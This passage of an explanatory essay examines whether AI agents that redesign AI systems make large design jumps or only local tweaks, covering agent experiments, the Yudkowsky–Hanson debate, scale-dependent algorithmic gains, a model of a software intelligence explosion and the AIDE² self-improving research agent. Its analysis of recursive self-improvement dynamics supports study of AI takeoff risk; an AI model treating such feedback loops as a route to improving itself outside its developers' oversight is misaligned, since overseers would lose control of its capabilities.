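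An experiment by Li and colleagues somewhat supports the idea that rules matter. They let Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite an agent's standing instructions over four rounds. One resulting rule requires the agent to stop after every five saved changes, check whether progress has stalled and, if it has, attempt a larger structural change. On one task the agent then replaced its Python program with one in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. This was a large change to the code, but rewriting a slow program in a faster language is a standard remedy. The new instructions did not clearly help on unrelated kinds of task.

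The agents also stay close to human designs because they are poor at predicting which untried designs will work, and large jumps depend on such predictions. Wang and colleagues tested this ability by taking the simulator away. All four agents at least matched the baseline designs on average when they could learn from repeated simulator results. Without those results, only GPT-5.5 did, and its average fell from 1.74 to 1.21 times the baseline.

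In 80 attempts without a simulator, the agents produced 56 designs that ran and met all the requirements. Of these, 31 were worse than the baseline, including 19 that the agent had predicted would be better. The agents also wrote programs to predict performance, but the rankings from GPT-5.5's programs typically had a Kendall's tau of only 0.20 with the simulator's ranking, about as poor as the shared-weight scores that misled the early architecture searches. Agents have a sound reason to stick to familiar designs if they can't tell which unfamiliar ones are good.

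### Older models, small budgets and the missing human comparison

All these experiments used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and more capable ones have appeared since. Agents built on newer models may well make better predictions and repeat variations less often. OpenAI's new method for multiplying matrices already shows that a later model can go beyond small changes to known designs. But the method is only indirect evidence about neural network design, because proofs can be checked exactly, while neural network scores are noisy.

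Small budgets also encourage familiar designs. Training for only five minutes favours changes that help immediately. Wijaya trained 20 architectures for both five minutes and two hours, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order. In the study by Yang and colleagues, an agent had one day and one GPU to compete with methods published over several years. A new kind of network often needs a lot of adjustment before it beats a mature one, so a human researcher with one day would probably also choose a known method. Even within these limits, the agents explored little, trying a median of 3.5 different designs in up to ten submissions.

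The greatest gap in the evidence is that it includes no comparable match rate for human researchers. Many human papers also change a training setting or combine two known methods, so the agents' rate of 45.3 per cent may not be unusually high. The human design spaces cannot provide a human rate, because people built them from the same 327 methods and every human method therefore fits by definition. A fairer test would measure each human method's distance from the methods published before it. If 40 per cent of human methods also matched an earlier method in every module, the agents would be hardly more conservative than human researchers.

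Such a test would still favour humans, because journals and conferences select for novelty. The 327 methods are the ones that people thought worth publishing, whereas the agents' figures include every design they submitted. The closest human equivalent would be the unpublished experiments in a laboratory's notebooks, most of which are probably small variations on the previous experiment too.

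## What these results imply for AI systems that redesign AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The research agents of early 2026 could already redesign small AI systems, but they mostly kept close to human methods. How well this predicts what later systems will do depends partly on how designs improve in general, which people were debating long before such agents existed.

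### Yudkowsky and Hanson on how designs improve

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats Good's argument as a question about how much better an AI system gets at designing AI when it works on its own design. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows if it leads to more than one. In the first reactor, in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky uses the comparison only to show why it matters so much whether the return is above or below one.

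Part of his case for high returns is that engineers can reach designs that evolution almost never finds. His essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* explains the obstacle with two genes. Gene B gives an animal a 5 per cent advantage, but only if the animal also carries gene A. While one animal in a hundred carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 per cent, and a new copy of B has a one in a thousand chance of spreading through the population. Once every animal carries A, the chance is about one in ten. A therefore has to spread first, so it must be useful without B. A freely rotating wheel is hard to evolve this way because a partly formed wheel is little use, and biologists know of only about three cases of one evolving.

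According to the essay, people can design a part to work with other parts that don't exist yet, and they can change several interdependent parts together. They can also learn from a single test, find the weak spot in a design and decide which changes are worth trying. Only the first two abilities are specific to large jumps. The others speed up any search, including one that moves in small steps, so evidence that AI systems have them is not evidence that those systems make large jumps.

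Yudkowsky expected the design jumps of early AI systems to be between those of natural selection and human engineers in size, and sufficiently advanced systems to make larger jumps than people do. The agents of early 2026 fit the first half of that prediction fairly well, although it is loose enough to fit many outcomes.

The economist Robin Hanson, who has debated these questions with Yudkowsky since 2008, expects intelligence to improve through many small gains. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gives the example of insects. He thinks an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things robustly in complicated surroundings, even if some AI researchers might argue that they can already reproduce its core abilities. No single clever change would let a machine do all those things. He also thinks that in software, getting many details right usually matters more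 than the overall architecture. Examples of big, lumpy innovations could change his mind.

Hanson mainly argues against the idea that one project could overtake the rest of the world within weeks. If progress consists of many small improvements by many teams, a single team will find it hard to outrun all the others, especially when teams can buy or copy one another's work. But Hanson's account of innovation is compatible with very rapid progress in AI as a whole, spread across many companies.

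### The sceptical inference

A sceptic could combine Hanson's account with the record of automated design in the following argument:

1. Automated searches have mostly tuned or recombined human designs, inside spaces that people set up.
2. These searches were a fair test. If programs could find much better designs far from human ones, some of them would have done so.
3. AI systems that redesign AI will search in much the same way.
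4. Their changes will therefore stay local.
5. Local changes add up to too little to make AI progress much faster.

The description of past searches is largely right for neural networks, with DiscoRL's learned predictions as a partial exception. It no longer holds for mathematical algorithms, where OpenAI's models replaced the central ideas behind the best methods for multiplying matrices and computing the Fourier transform. The other steps in the argument are less certain. That local changes add up to little is a separate claim about the rate of progress, and comparing old and new designs cannot establish it.

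### Whether the systems understand what they change

The obvious objection to applying these results to reasoning models is that the early searches had no understanding of what they were changing. The controller behind NASNet learned which choices tended to go with high scores, and the evolutionary searches did not explicitly learn even that. Neither could work out why a skip connection helps, or what else would have to change if it were removed. A reasoning model can read the research, form a hypothesis about a failure and rewrite several parts of a program accordingly. The early searches may therefore be weak evidence about what reasoning models can do.

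One reply is that a model can know a lot about a subject and still do poor research on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of language-model use, plus computing power for experiments and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

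The agents did all the engineering without help. They started with ideas much like those of the human researchers, but rejected them after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed approach afterwards, although they still had more than half of their language-model budget at the end. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers and continuing in the same direction.

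This behaviour would make large jumps unlikely even for a system that understands its subject, because the first version of an unfamiliar design often fails. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly all the same faults when they repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent program. Still, they tested only two questions. The graders also knew an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

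A more direct test of whether models can make large design jumps would be to have them predict how well unfamiliar designs will perform before anyone trains those designs. The agents that designed computer hardware without a simulator did badly at this. But more capable models have appeared since both experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat theirs with some of these models.

### Whether human researchers do anything different

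Human researchers also spend most of their time recombining known parts, and even the transformer was largely a recombination. If sceptics require a design to be made of entirely new parts, hardly any human work would qualify.

The grades that Kirgis and colleagues collected fit this objection, because lack of novelty was not the agents' main weakness. One agent's paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark on any criterion. The other agent's paper scored 2, and none of its other marks were higher. The graders objected more to the choice of data and experiments, the unclear writing, and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

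The sceptic can reply that the typical paper is the wrong comparison, because human research occasionally produces a design like the transformer, which dropped the recurrence that most language networks of the time relied on. No automated search has yet made such a change to a neural network.

The samples are too small to show that agents can't make large design jumps. Yang and colleagues, who counted the modules in which agents' designs differed from human ones, examined about 700 designs. None fell outside the human design space and also ranked in the top quarter for its task. By the rule of three, finding none in 700 rules out only success rates above roughly one in 233, and that calculation assumes the designs were independent, which they were not. Thousands of people were publishing work on neural networks in the years before the transformer, and only a few of their designs changed the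 field as much as the transformer did. If agents made such jumps as rarely as people do, a study of this size would probably miss them.

This removes much of the contrast between people and machines, but it does not show that machines make such jumps in network design. It also suggests how machines might make more of them. If one design in 10,000 succeeds, a researcher who tries ten a year would probably never find one, but a company that tries 100,000 could expect about ten successes, provided its tests can recognise them.

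### Large gains that small tests miss

Tests of neural networks are noisy and take a lot of computation, unlike the exact checks on mathematical algorithms, so a search may find an excellent design and discard it.

Noise only partly explains the lack of large jumps. The small-model tests in ASI-ARCH had a standard error of about 0.8 points, which could easily hide a half-point gain but not a five-point gain. If the searches had come across designs that were far better at the tested size, someone would probably have noticed.

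A more serious problem is that some designs are far better only at a larger size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the period's main innovations on small models and could account for a factor of less than 10. They estimated from other studies that the untested innovations added less than another factor of 10.

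They then trained LSTMs and transformers with different amounts of computation and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. By extrapolating to large models, they accounted for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. A better balance between model size and training data also helped more at larger scales, but many other innovations showed little such effect. The ordinary gains came to a factor of less than 100 in total, so at least a factor of about 70 came from benefits that grow with scale. These figures rest on long extrapolations, and a factor of about three remains unexplained.

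Suppose a new architecture is as efficient as the old one at the size used for testing, but its relative efficiency grows as computation to the power 0.2. With a million times more computation, it is 10^(6 × 0.2), or about 16, times as efficient as the old one. A search that tests only small models may well discard it in favour of a minor adjustment that improves efficiency by 5 per cent at every size.

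Most of the searches described so far used small models or short training runs. Several of them, including the search that led to Lion, retested their best designs at larger sizes. Retesting removes designs that work only at small scale, but it can't recover designs that were rejected because they did poorly at that scale. A search could instead train each candidate at several sizes and score it by how fast it improves with size, though this would take more compute and the estimated rate of improvement would be noisy.

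The assumption that past searches were a fair test is therefore weak for the kind of gains that mattered most historically. It is also doubtful because nobody has run these searches at anything like the scale of the largest training runs. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that developers don't spend huge amounts of computation on architecture search because it is such an inefficient way to improve capability. The sceptic can still point out that most of the early search spaces didn't contain a change as large as the transformer, so better tests alone would not have helped those searches.

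These results also complicate the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. One design change seems to account for more of the measured progress than all the small improvements together, and Hanson did not expect a single change to matter this much. But the change did not produce a sudden jump in capability, because its benefit arrived over years as computing power grew. Nor did it put one project far ahead of the rest, because the design was published and every company could use it.

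### Small gains that compound

Even if every change an AI system makes is small, progress could accelerate, because each improvement speeds up the search for the next one. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Eth and Davidson work out when this would happen. They imagine AI systems that can do all the work of AI research on a fixed amount of hardware. As software improves, the same hardware can run more AI researchers, but further improvements become harder to find. They stress that their analysis does not require a sudden jump in capability.

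In their simplest model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. The same hardware can then run two AI researchers. Whether later doublings come faster or slower depends on how many papers each one takes.

| Case | Papers needed for each doubling | AI researchers at work | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
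| Steady | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Speeding up | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In the last case each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The times add up to 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months, at which point progress in the model becomes infinite. Physical limits would slow progress before then, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

More generally, let r be the number of times the software's efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling then takes

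2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. Progress speeds up if r is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r = 3, the next ones take about 19, 12 and 8 days. With r = 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days, which is slower each time but still makes the software about 30 times better in a little under a year.

The blind search described at the start finds about ln G improvements in G random draws. If each improvement multiplies efficiency by a factor x, efficiency grows as x^(ln G) = G^(ln x), so r = ln x. Blind search therefore meets the condition for speeding up only if each improvement multiplies efficiency by more than e, or about 2.7. Hardly any improvement to a mature design is that large. To speed up through smaller gains, a search has to find them much more often than blind search does, so knowing where to look matters for compounding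 as well as for jumps.

Forethought estimates r for several fields by comparing how fast efficiency and research effort grew. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for the amount of data needed in reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Eth and Davidson raise these figures to a rough range of 1 to 4 to account for improvements that efficiency doesn't capture, such as new abilities. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments and the AI researchers in the model do not. With r in that range, progress could either speed up or slow down.

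Gundlach and colleagues' findings make the lower part of the range more plausible. If most of the measured gain came from designs that improve with scale, part of what looks like better software was due to growing hardware. The gains that did not depend on scale were less than 100-fold over 11 years, or at most one doubling every 20 months. A large AI workforce could find such gains much faster than people did, but it would exhaust them sooner.

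Training time is another obstacle, because the largest models take months to train, however quickly an AI system thinks of improvements. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, and that some improvements, such as better prompts or better programs around a model, need no retraining. They expect long training runs to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it.

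Small gains can also run out. In October and November 2026, online contributors improved one method for the Fourier transform until their gains almost vanished, and a method based on a different idea then did far better. Within a single family of designs, r may start above 1 and fall towards zero, and progress can then continue only if someone finds a new family. An acceleration driven by small gains may therefore last only as long as the current family has room to improve, so compounding and jumps are not really alternatives.

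### A system that rewrites research agents

Eth and Davidson's model begins when AI systems can do all of AI research, which they can't yet. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to refine a smaller model after its initial training, saving researchers several weeks. They add that OpenAI's 81-page technical description doesn't mention this contribution. Even if the claim is accurate, it is evidence only about speed, because an agent can save that much time by doing the work in the usual way, without finding a new approach.

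*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the feedback itself. Its system, AIDE², leaves the language model unchanged and rewrites the program around it. That program determines what the model sees, which solutions it develops and when it starts afresh. An outer agent proposes a rewrite of an inner research agent, which then works on a set of AI research and programming problems within a fixed budget. The system keeps the rewrite only if the inner agent's solutions score better on hidden tests.

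In eight days AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years got 0.749. The final version also did better than the human-built agent on three of four outside benchmarks and was nearly level with it on the fourth. On one set of programming contests it scored 1,790, compared with 1,536 for the starting agent and 1,511 for the human-built one.

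The changes were useful but familiar. The final agent divides its effort among five styles of solution, using a standard rule that favours styles that have done well but still tries the others. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which leaves more of the budget for new attempts. Srikanth and colleagues compared ten kinds of rejected proposal with earlier research and found human precedents for nine. The tenth, which treated frequent returns to the same solution as a warning of overfitting, scored slightly worse than the agent it would have replaced. AIDE² keeps only rewrites that help immediately, so it improves one edit at a time, and its success is hardly evidence of large design jumps.

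The seven acceptances are also weaker evidence of compounding than they look. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, for an average of 4.3 across the three runs. A hundred independent draws would set a new best about 4.2 times after the first draw, on average, even if nothing carried over from one draw to the next. The comparison is rough, because the starting agent was not a random draw and some rewrites failed to run. The results on outside benchmarks show that the final agent was better than the original, but showing that each version helped to find the next would require a control in which the system rewrites the original agent every time.

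For the process to accelerate, the improved agent must also be better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by comparing a version of the agent from halfway through the run with the human-built agent in the outer role. Each ran three times for 50 steps from the same starting point. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the machine-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The machine-improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that three of each were too few to tell whether this was luck.
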